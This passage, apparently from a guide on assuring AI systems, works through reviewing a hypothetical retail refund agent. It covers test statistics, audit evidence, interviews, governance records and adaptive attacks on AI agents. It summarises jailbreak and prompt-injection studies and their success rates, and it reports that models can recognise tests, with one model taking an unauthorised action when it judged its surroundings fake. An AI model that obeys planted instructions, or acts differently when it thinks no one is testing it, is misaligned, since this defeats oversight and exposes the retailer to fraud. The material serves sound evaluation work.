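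A tester using formal methods tries to prove mathematically that a network behaves correctly on every input in a defined region. According to Part 2, by ISO/IEC (2023), the result may be a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. A proof covers every input in the region, which sampling cannot do. However, the region is normally a small neighbourhood around a known input, and nobody can mathematically define a region that contains all honest complaints about a lamp. The refund reviewer also has no access to the rented model's weights.

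Formal methods are more useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that enforces criterion 3, the £200 cap on each order. If the payment tool adds up earlier refunds and blocks anything over the cap, and the agent has no other way to pay, a proof about that short piece of code can show that the cap holds whatever the model does. If the cap exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions, the reviewer can test whether the model follows it but cannot prove that it always will.

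The empirical methods in Part 1 are field trials, a posteriori testing (judging results after the event) and benchmarking. The retailer could run a field trial by letting the agent decide a small share of live claims while staff check every decision. This might reveal problems nobody thought to test for, such as customers who paste in an entire email thread, but a trial in a quiet month gives little information about how the agent would perform at Christmas. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, makes it easy to compare systems, but its tasks may have little to do with refunds.

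### What 300 clean trials show

Assume that the agent passes criterion 1 and pays none of the 300 false claims. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times, or (1 − p)^300. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, the reviewer sets this chance equal to 5 per cent:

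(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

300 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/300, or 1 per cent. The exact answer is 0.99 per cent. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

A 1% bound allows 10,000 failures in a million requests of the same kind, which would cost £2 million at £200 each. The retailer will not receive a million false claims soon, and the true failure rate may be far below 1%, but the insurer cannot infer a lower rate from 300 trials. To support a bound of one failure in 100,000, the reviewer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

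The bound also depends on how the reviewer built the sample. If the 300 claims are 30 stories with ten rewordings each, the trials are not independent. In the worst case they provide little more information than 30 trials, and the bound rises to nearly 10 per cent. The claims also have to be a random sample of the false claims that the insurer cares about, and nobody has a complete list of those. Past fraud cases are a reasonable start, though they include only the frauds that were detected.

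Chance also affects whether an agent passes. An agent that pays 0.5 per cent of false claims has a 22 per cent chance of passing criterion 1. Criterion 2 requires 95 per cent agreement with staff on 1,000 past claims, and an agent whose true rate is exactly 95 per cent would pass about half the time. If the insurer wants good evidence that the true rate exceeds 95 per cent, the reviewer should require at least 962 matches.

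### Attackers who try again

A fraudster can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

An attack that works 0.5 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.995^200), and a 90 per cent chance in 460. A single success may also be worth more than one refund, because a fraudster who finds a wording that works can reuse it or sell it. The retailer can reduce the number of attempts by limiting claims per account and having staff look at customers who keep rephrasing a refused claim. The reviewer should therefore test these controls as well as the model.

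The rule of three bounds the average failure rate over a random sample, so it does not protect the insurer against an attacker who chooses claims deliberately. Suppose one strange phrase makes the agent pay every time but appears in only one ordinary claim in ten million. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it, and the average failure rate would be close to zero, but somebody who found the phrase would succeed on every attempt. In the notation above, random trials estimate R(f), while the attacker searches S(x) for the worst case. An adaptive attacker also learns from each refusal and changes tactics when the retailer adds a filter.

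### Tests with adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. The retest used automated attacks chosen to suit each defence and a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. One defence that had let through 2 per cent of attacks on a fixed test set let through 96 per cent in the retest. On a selected subset of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

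Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to find out whether the defences could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their study therefore doesn't show that an ordinary customer could do the same. They think filters still have some value against unsophisticated attackers, who probably account for most refund fraud. But a reviewer cannot treat a good score on a list of old attacks as evidence of resistance to new ones. Nasr and colleagues also think that attacking a defence can show only that determined attempts to break it failed, not that it is robust.

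*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions, compared with 27.1 per cent for attacks hidden in outside material that the agent read. The organisers then collected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt produced 20 to 60 per cent of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts brought the share close to 100 per cent for most models. If the refund agent reads courier notes or attached documents, the reviewer should test those routes as well as the chat box.

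*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. The 464 participants tried about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation before they attacked, which real attackers usually cannot, but they had only one turn to succeed.

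The choice of denominator also affects these figures. Participants could try an attack privately and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. A report that gives a success rate without stating the denominator is therefore hard to interpret.

The study closest to the refund agent is *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), which tested customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. The retail agents often failed to enforce even a simple rule to check the customer's identity first. Generic jailbreaks were much less effective than attacks designed around the company's own policy, so a reviewer who runs only a standard library of jailbreaks would underestimate the danger. At least some of the refund agent's testers should know the refund policy well enough to look for loopholes.

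Newer models resist old attacks much better. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive search broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5 per cent of the requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar gap for prompt injection. On a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks, the success rate was 0.1 per cent for one attempt and 1.0 per cent for up to 15. An automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios succeeded in 9.26 per cent of its attempts, and at least once in 31 of the scenarios.

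That attacker made 200 attempts per scenario, so the results can be used to check the formula for repeated attempts. The last column of the table shows how many scenarios the attacker would have broken if every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed. The figures are for models with extended reasoning switched on, and "probes" are extra checks that look for planted instructions.

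| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, of 40 | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no probes | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1, with probes | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Opus 5, no probes | 2.68% | 27 | 40 |
| Opus 5, with probes | 0.39% | 11 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5, no probes | 0.30% | 7 | 18 |
| Sonnet 5, with probes | 0.09% | 5 | 7 |

In every row, the attacker broke fewer scenarios than the formula predicts, because the successes were concentrated in some scenarios while all 200 attempts failed in others. The 63 per cent figure for the refund agent is therefore only a rough guide. If a 0.5 per cent success rate comes from one weak point in the refund policy, a fraudster who finds it will succeed far more often than the formula predicts, and one who never finds it will get nothing. A reviewer should report the success rate for each type of fraud as well as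 the average.

Sonnet 5 also did better than the more capable Fable 5.1. This may be partly because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models. But capability and robustness were also only weakly linked in both contests. If the developer of the rented model replaces it with a more capable one, the retailer cannot assume that the refund agent has become harder to trick.

### Models that recognise a test

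The calculations so far assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Some models can tell the two apart, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns against confusing three things: recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic,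 OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

These scores measure what models can do when asked, assuming they answer honestly, but not how often they consider the question unprompted. The scores also depend on the materials. About 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the real-use transcripts seemed was explained by which model had written them.

Reviewers can count how often a model suggests, unprompted, that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute measured this while checking whether models would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent of cases and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1 per cent. Rates can be much lower in less dramatic settings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference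 Cues* (2026) found rates below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

If a model does not mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it has not noticed the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models and found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers did not mention a test, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did.

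The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research describes an experiment in which covert behaviour increased after researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little difference in behaviour when a model stated that it was in a test. Any bias can also run in either direction, making a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, it found cases where the model seemed to recognise a test, did not mention it and behaved well. In other cases, the model seemed to treat its surroundings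 as fake and took an unauthorised action.

One response is to make the test more realistic. The UK institute copied the tools and request patterns of a real coding assistant and compared its simulations with its own staff's sessions. On ordinary coding tasks, no model picked out the simulation more than 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to distinguish from real use. Souly and colleagues point out that a more realistic setting cannot fix this if the task itself reveals the test, which it may do because people don't normally ask models to do such work.

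The refund reviewer has an easier job, because false refund claims are part of the agent's normal work. Plausible order numbers, real products and a dummy account without "TEST" in its name should remove many of the clues that a claim is a test. The reviewer can also replay past customer claims and compare the test copy's decisions with those the same version of the agent made live. If the test copy is noticeably stricter, its results may not apply to the live agent. This check works best for honest claims, since the retailer may never have found out which past customers were lying.

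Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress the signal that marks a situation as a test and see whether the behaviour changes. The refund reviewer cannot do this. Li and colleagues recommend reporting, for every safety evaluation, how recognisable the tests were. A reviewer can measure this without access to the internals.

Sometimes an assessor is right to withhold a conclusion. Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Heidari and colleagues report that Apollo declined to issue an assessment. Readers learned less than they had hoped, but a favorable assessment based on those tests would have been misleading.

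### What a test record must contain

A test record should let another reviewer repeat the test and decide whether the new result agrees with the old one. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the results agree if they differ by no more than chance would explain, even if some individual answers don't match.

A test report can be wrong about which model was tested or which settings were used. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answered in place of Fable 5. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer, so an evaluator who kept only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. In later tests of Fable 5.1 on the fixed prompt-injection benchmark, the older model handled 23 per cent of runs. Anthropic also reports that Gray Swan had mislabelled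 some earlier results as "without thinking" because a change in default settings had left the reasoning mode on.

Test results can also depend on the software around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that the same added software raised one model's score on a measure to the maximum but left another's unchanged. It recommends reporting the exact configuration, which also helps readers notice later configuration drift.

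Scoring can also introduce errors. In the UK institute's study, an automated grader flagged some transcripts as possible sabotage, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. The institute's simulations could also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach after a refusal or a mention of testing. One test could contain several versions of a conversation, so the researchers reported separately whether an outcome occurred in the last version, whether it occurred in any version, and the share of versions in which it occurred.

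For the refund agent, the record should contain:

- The configuration named in the scope statement, together with the reasoning settings, the dates of testing and the model that actually produced each answer.
- The test claims in full, with an explanation of how the reviewer chose them, which are rewordings of the same story and which changes count as fair.
- Every run, including the agent's replies, its payments, any errors and retries, and the runs that the reviewer discarded, with reasons.
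- The attackers' experience, what they knew about the agent, how long they worked, how many attempts they made and why they stopped.
- The scoring rules, any automated grader and its pass threshold, the results of human checks, and the numerator and denominator of every percentage.
- Any sign that the model recognised the test, and how the reviewer looked for it.

The full record should not be public, since it would give fraudsters a list of claims that work. Dziemian and colleagues faced a similar problem. They shared their full data with government institutes in Britain and the United States, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. The insurer could get a summary, and the reviewer could keep the successful claims for the retailer and for later retests. Retests will show whether the retailer has fixed the known weaknesses, but somebody still has to look for new ones. If the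 developer withdraws the rented model, it may be impossible to repeat the tests exactly, so the reviewer should keep the complete outputs so that another reviewer could at least rescore them.

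## Governance evidence: which records count and how they are tested

The reviewer can check most of the refund agent's criteria by running tests. But criterion 5 covers whether, between April and September, staff ran the standard tests before every change and a named manager approved the results. The reviewer was not there, so the evidence has to come from records and from the staff.

### What the records show

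It helps to sort governance evidence by subject, because a company can keep excellent records on one subject and almost none on another.

| Subject | Typical records | Use in the refund review |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Organisation charts, job descriptions, written limits on what each person may approve | Finding out who may approve a large refund or a change to the agent |
| Decisions | Release checklists, signed acceptances of known risks, board minutes | Finding out who let the agent go live and which weaknesses they knew about |
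| Development | Records of where data came from, training and evaluation logs | Checking how the retailer built its standard tests and what results it got |
| Change control | Change requests, code history, test results, approvals | Matching every change in the period with its tests and approval |
| Incidents and escalation | Incident reports, message threads, customer complaints | Finding out how fast staff reacted to a wrong payment and whom they told |
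| Human oversight | Approval queues, records of overruled decisions, staff rotas | Checking whether staff had the time and information to refuse a refund |
| Suppliers | Contracts, technical documentation, update notices | Finding out when the developer changed the rented model |

Brundage and colleagues list the organisational evidence they expect at each of their AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the company supplies an organisation chart, a list of key staff, attestations about how it trains its models, and written representations, which are statements signed by managers. The reviewer reads these documents and interviews key staff about the governance structure and reporting lines. Most of this evidence either shows who is responsible for what or consists of the company's own assertions. A signed statement is still useful because it identifies who must answer for a false claim. But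 Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer at this level cannot detect gaps between documentation and practice.

At AAL-2, the company also gives the reviewer its safety and security documentation, records of governance decisions, parts of the training data and information about past incidents. The reviewer studies release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interviews staff from safety, security, policy and product teams. This is enough to find carelessness, as well as gaps between policy and practice in the areas the reviewer examines. For example, the reviewer could conclude that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment.

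Supplier records are often the hardest to get. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, drew on interviews with 28 people in government, industry and academia. They report that data provenance (where the data came from and who handled it) has been called the "biggest issue" for AI from outside suppliers. Somebody may have tampered with the data, and worries about copyright keep suppliers from being fully open. Powell and Oswald want the supplier and customer to fill in a system card together, a structured document that collects evidence on matters such as the supply chain, performance, security and legal compliance. They also propose contract clauses that oblige suppliers to disclose more.

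A national security agency may be able to insist on such clauses, but the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a summary of the same framework, still lists suppliers' reluctance to share information as a limitation. A retailer that rents a model on standard terms has much less bargaining power, so the refund reviewer may get only the developer's public documents and update notices.

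### How reviewers judge a record

Financial auditors have detailed rules for judging evidence, and reviewers of AI systems can borrow much of the reasoning. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1105* requires evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and an auditor needs more when the risk is higher. Appropriateness refers to its quality, which depends on its relevance and reliability. More of the same evidence cannot make up for poor quality, so ten emails from managers saying that staff always test their changes are a poor substitute for the test logs.

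A reliable record can still be irrelevant to the question. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether staff approved every large refund. Sampling the list of approvals will never turn up an unapproved refund, because every refund on that list has an approval. The reviewer should start from the payment log and look for the matching approvals. The same approach applies to criterion 5. An engineer who skipped the change procedure probably didn't fill in a change request either, so the reviewer should start from the history of the agent's code and instructions and look for the matching change requests.

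The PCAOB gives several general rules about the reliability of evidence. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. Information the company produces is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

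For similar reasons, a record that a system made automatically at the time usually outweighs a statement written later. If the payment tool logged a £640 refund at 14:07 on 12 June, it did so before anyone knew a reviewer would ask about that refund. A manager who writes in October that staff checked all large refunds in June is relying on memory and knows which answer the insurer would like.

An engineer with administrator rights might be able to delete entries from an automatic record, or a week of data might have disappeared when the retailer moved to a new server. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of company information, or the controls that protect it. The refund reviewer could compare the payment log with the bank's records and check who can edit the log. Even in an accurate log, an entry recording an employee's approval at 14:09 shows only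 that somebody using her account clicked a button, not that she looked at the customer's photograph.

The reviewer also needs to check outside documents that arrive through the company. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor must understand how the company received and stored such information, and either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over it. If the retailer forwards the developer's notice of a model update, the reviewer could also ask the developer to confirm the date directly.

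In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed a revision of ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. The draft contains a new definition of evidence for the digital environment and stronger requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. The consultation closes on 15 December 2026. The IAASB chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so reviewers of AI systems will still have to work out for themselves what makes an agent's log reliable.

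### The main procedures

Consider one control in the refund system, human approval of high-value refunds. When a refund would take the total for an order above £200, the agent puts the case in a queue. A member of the refund team examines the claim and approves or refuses it, and the payment tool releases the money only after an approval. The reviewer can investigate this control in several ways:

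- **Inquiry** means asking people. The head of customer service explains who works on the queue and what they look for. The PCAOB warns that inquiry of company staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control is effective.
- **Inspection** means examining records or other material, such as the written procedure and the approval entries for past refunds.
- **Observation** means watching the work. The reviewer might sit with the refund team for an afternoon, but would learn only about that afternoon, and people may be more careful when somebody is watching.
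- **A walkthrough** follows one case from start to finish. The reviewer traces a refund from the customer's complaint to the bank payment, noting each step and who is responsible for it. This can reveal steps that the written procedure leaves out.
- **Re-performance** means doing the work again independently. The reviewer takes an old claim, looks at the evidence that the employee had, decides whether to approve it and compares the two decisions.

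Re-performance also works for technical claims. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues expect reviewers to reproduce a sample of the company's own model evaluations to check that staff ran them as described. The reviewer can then compare a governance record, such as a release checklist with "evaluation passed" ticked, with a result they have seen first-hand.

The procedures are more useful together because the results of one can contradict those of another. If the engineer says that nobody can bypass the approval queue but the code history shows that someone switched it off for two hours in May, the reviewer has to find out why. The PCAOB requires auditors to do further work when evidence from different sources conflicts, and to consider whether the conflict affects the rest of the audit. The engineer may have forgotten, but the reviewer now has a reason to check her other answers more carefully.

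### Design and operating effectiveness

The difference between having good rules and following them also applies to a single control. The reviewer judges its design by asking whether it would prevent or catch the problem if everyone followed it, and its operating effectiveness by asking whether it worked throughout the period.

For the approval of high-value refunds to work, the payment tool has to add up earlier refunds on the same order, or a customer could avoid approval by claiming for the £900 sofa in five parts. The approver needs to see the complaint, the photographs and the customer's past claims, because somebody who sees only the agent's recommendation will probably accept it. Nobody should be able to release the money without going through the approval queue. If managers judge the refund team only on how fast it clears the queue, staff will have a reason to approve doubtful claims.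 Reviewers should be able to check most of this with a walkthrough, interviews and a look at the tool's code.

If the design is sound, the reviewer needs evidence from the whole six months, since a control that worked in October may not have worked in May. The automatic and human parts of the control need different tests. The code that blocks unapproved payments should work the same way until someone changes it, so the reviewer can test a few varied cases and then read the change history. An employee's care can vary from day to day, so the reviewer has to look at many more cases.

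If 1,200 of the refunds that the retailer paid in the period needed approval, software can compare all 1,200 with the approval log and list any that lack an approval. The PCAOB gives this kind of automated check as one situation in which an auditor might examine every item. But the comparison cannot show whether the approver considered the evidence. A person has to study individual cases to find that out, and studying all 1,200 would take too long.

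### What a sample of approvals shows

The reviewer draws 25 of the 1,200 refunds at random and finds no exceptions, meaning cases in which the approver did not make the required checks. By the same zero-failure formula as for clean test results, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent, so roughly 135 refunds could have gone through without a proper check. If those refunds averaged £400, they would total £54,000, although many of the claims would have been valid anyway. With a clean sample of 60, the upper bound falls to about 5 per cent, or roughly 58 refunds.

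The table also shows the effect of finding one exception and how easily a sample can miss a problem. The bounds are at 95 per cent confidence.

| Sample size | Upper bound with no exceptions | Upper bound with one exception | Chance of finding no exceptions if the true rate is 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% | 28% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 5% |

Whether 25 cases are enough depends on how the insurer would use the result. They may be enough to show that approval is not a complete sham, but they would not support a claim that staff check at least 95 per cent of large refunds properly.

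The calculation also assumes that the reviewer chose the cases at random from a complete list. If the retailer supplies 25 files of its own choice, the bound does not apply. Reviewers often have good reason to choose particular cases, such as the largest refunds or those that staff approved at three in the morning. This is a better way to find problems, but the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project the results to the whole population. If 6 of the 20 strangest refunds are exceptions, the reviewer cannot conclude that 30 per cent of all approvals are defective. A report should give the results of random and deliberate selections separately.

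Criterion 5 requires tests and approval before every change, so one untested change is enough to fail it. Sampling is therefore the wrong method. If the retailer made 14 changes in the six months, the reviewer can examine all 14, whereas a clean sample of five would leave nine unchecked.

### The objection that reviews reward paperwork

Critics argue that governance reviews measure how well a company keeps records. A careless company with good templates may do better than a small team that tests its software carefully but keeps few notes. A dishonest company can also invent records.

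A dispute over the American start-up Delve shows how this might happen. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. In March 2026 an anonymous former client, deepdelver, published a long list of accusations in *Delve*. According to deepdelver, the platform supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened, ten ready-made risks for the risk assessment and three ready-made incidents for the security exercise, and customers only had to accept them. Deepdelver also alleges that customers could publish a web page describing their security measures before doing any of the work, and that the page listed a penetration test that never took place.

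deepdelver's most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that the audit firms simply signed them. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the investigation found 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports to be nearly identical. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

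Similar wording is fairly weak evidence of fraud, since accountants use templates and many small software companies have similar controls. The client's account of its own conduct is harder to dismiss because it is partly a confession that the client adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. The client also reports that Delve signed off on the client's compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, although some of the client's laptops had no disk encryption. But the accuser is anonymous, and a client with a grievance may have left out facts that favour Delve.

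The accounting profession appears to see a problem with hurried reviews that goes beyond the Delve case, though this does not confirm the accusations against Delve. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* had already warned in February 2026 that accountants were signing reports within days or weeks and that agreeing to unrealistic deadlines threatened their independence. In May an official of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, complained that some firms relied too heavily on outside platforms and did not apply the professional judgement that its standards require. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA's peer reviewers have been monitoring firms that produce many such reports.

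A reviewer who only inspects documents could easily accept invented minutes. Inventing everything that a real meeting leaves behind is much harder, so the reviewer could ask two directors separately what they discussed, check their calendars and look for the decisions that should have followed. A real security exercise should likewise leave alerts, logins and messages in systems that the person who wrote the report may not control.

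Surprise also makes fabrication harder. If the refund reviewer names 25 cases on Monday and collects the files on Friday, the retailer has four days to fill in missing approvals. Choosing the cases on the spot and taking the entries directly from the log is safer. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs, systematic comparison of public and private documents, and protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. At AAL-4 they add unannounced inspections. They also want reviewers to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, so that companies don't benefit from hiding bad records.

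These measures only reduce the problem. Even at AAL-2, reviewers assume the company is not actively deceiving them and the areas they sampled are representative. Brundage and colleagues expect such a review to miss sophisticated fraud and long-running concealment. An insurer that suspects deliberate deception therefore needs a more intrusive review, and requesting more documents will not help much.

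### What interviews add

People can tell a reviewer things that nobody wrote down, such as who really makes a decision, which steps staff skip when busy, and whether a manager gets annoyed when somebody delays a release. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may even reveal problems they have not shared with senior management. Reviewers should talk to people in different jobs, because a head of customer service may describe the refund procedure as she designed it, while the refund team can describe what happens on a busy afternoon. Reviewers can work from prepared questions, as in the interview protocol Kim and colleagues developed, but they also need time for unexpected answers.

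Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Money can be another reason. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the rewards, and suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's value could have a similar effect at an AI developer. Reading internal messages cannot fully replace interviews, because staff who know that a reviewer will read their messages may move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

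Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys, protection for whistleblowers and clear advice about what employees may legally disclose. The refund review's scope statement provides for interviews with only two members of the refund team, which is a weakness because the retailer could easily guess who had complained. The reviewer could add an anonymous survey of the whole team and record it as a dated amendment to the scope.

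Suppose an employee writes in the anonymous survey that after a bank holiday, the supervisor clears the backlog by approving every refund below £300 without looking at it. The written procedure does not allow this. The reviewer should not report the claim as fact on one employee's word, but can check it against the approval log. The log contains 60 approvals below £300 on the days after bank holidays, most of them only a few seconds apart. These are 5 per cent of the 1,200 refunds, so a random sample of 25 had a 28 per cent chance of including none of them, but the reviewer can now examine all 60.

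## Joining test results and governance records in one conclusion

The 60 hurried approvals also affect how the insurer should read the reviewer's tests. Criterion 3 lets the agent pay more than £200 on an order if staff approve, so a clean test shows only that the agent sends large claims to the approval queue. If a supervisor approves a false £280 claim without reading it, the claim is paid even though the agent worked as designed. The approval log shows this weakness, which no test of the agent would have found.

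### How each kind of evidence checks the other

Records can show whether the version the reviewer tested is still live and how the retailer handled earlier failures. Suppose the retailer's own tests in June found that the agent paid claims for "missing" parcels that customers had signed for, and an engineer marked the ticket "fixed" and closed it. The closed ticket shows only that the engineer thought the problem was solved. The reviewer can resubmit the same claim and then try a dozen rewordings, since the engineer may have blocked one phrase without fixing the underlying weakness.

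Tests can check documents in a similar way. The retailer's fraud policy may require the agent to refuse any customer who has already had five claims refused that day. The reviewer, posing as such a customer, sends a sixth claim from a new email address. If the agent pays it because the filter counts claims by email address, the safeguard offers little protection. A reviewer who had only read the policy and seen that the filter was switched on might have recorded it as sound. The reviewer still needs the logs to judge the filter's operating effectiveness over the whole period.

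Evidence of a different kind can also add more confidence than a repetition of the same kind. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a formula for this from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. For a claim C, first evidence E1 and second evidence E2,

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence, E2, raises the probability of the claim. It is large when E2 would be likely if the claim were true but unlikely otherwise.

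Suppose 300 clean tests have made the insurer 80 per cent confident that the live refund agent rarely pays false claims. Its main remaining worry is that the live agent differs from the test copy. Another 300 similar tests would probably be clean either way, say with a probability of 99 per cent if the insurer is right and 90 per cent if it is wrong, so clean results would raise its confidence only to 81 per cent. A file-by-file comparison of the two agents might show a match with a probability of 95 per cent if the insurer is right and 30 per cent if it is wrong, so a match would raise its confidence to 93 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but the match raises confidence more because it addresses the worry that the first tests left open.

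### Clean tests on version 4.1

On 5 October the live refund agent was version 4.1, and the reviewer spent three weeks testing a copy of it. The agent paid none of the 300 false claims, agreed with the two experienced staff on 968 of the 1,000 past claims, kept to the £200 cap and revealed no other customer's data. When the reviewer compared the copy with the live agent again on 23 October, as the scope statement requires, the live agent was version 4.3. According to the change log, version 4.2 corrected a misspelled product name in the instructions on 13 October. Version 4.3 added a second payment tool on 20 October, which issues refunds as gift cards.

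The results are still true of version 4.1, but customers no longer use it. Under the scope statement, the conclusion lapses if the retailer adds a tool. The new tool matters most for criterion 3. The original payment tool adds up the refunds it has already paid on an order, but it may not count gift cards. In that case a customer could get £180 back on a bank card and another £180 as a gift card without staff approving the £360 total. The other results don't carry over automatically either, because the model's instructions now include a tool that was absent from the tests, and this could change its decisions on ordinary claims.

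For version 4.3, an engineer filed a change request, the agent passed the standard tests, and the named manager approved the release. But the retailer wrote those tests before it offered gift-card refunds, so none used the new gift-card tool, and the procedure does not require staff to add tests when they add a tool. The October change falls outside the period for criterion 5, which ended in September, but it counts against criterion 6 because staff followed the procedure, which could not have caught a breach of the cap through gift cards.

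| Criterion | Evidence | Conclusion on 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| 1. False claims | Version 4.1 paid none of 300 | Version 4.1 met it; no conclusion on 4.3 |
| 2. Agreement with staff | Version 4.1 matched on 968 of 1,000 | Version 4.1 met it; no conclusion on 4.3 |
| 3. The £200 cap | Version 4.1 kept to it in every test | Version 4.1 met it; no conclusion on 4.3, and a warning about gift cards |
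| 4. Other customers' data | Version 4.1 revealed none | Version 4.1 met it; no conclusion on 4.3 |
| 5. Tests and approval before each change | Complete records for all 14 changes from April to September | Met |
| 6. Adequate change procedure | No standard test covers gift cards, and no rule requires one | Not met |

The reviewer cannot report that "the refund agent" passed, and has no grounds to report that version 4.3 failed criteria 1 to 4. If the insurer needs a conclusion on the live agent, the reviewer can add a dated amendment to the scope and test version 4.3. Rerunning the scripted claims should be quick, but someone would also have to write new ones that combine the two payment tools. Alternatively, the retailer could go back to version 4.1 until its own tests cover gift cards, and the reviewer could confirm that the live files match the tested ones. None of the six criteria covers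 whether approvers look at the claims, so the report should describe the 60 hurried approvals separately.

### A training record that changes the meaning of a test

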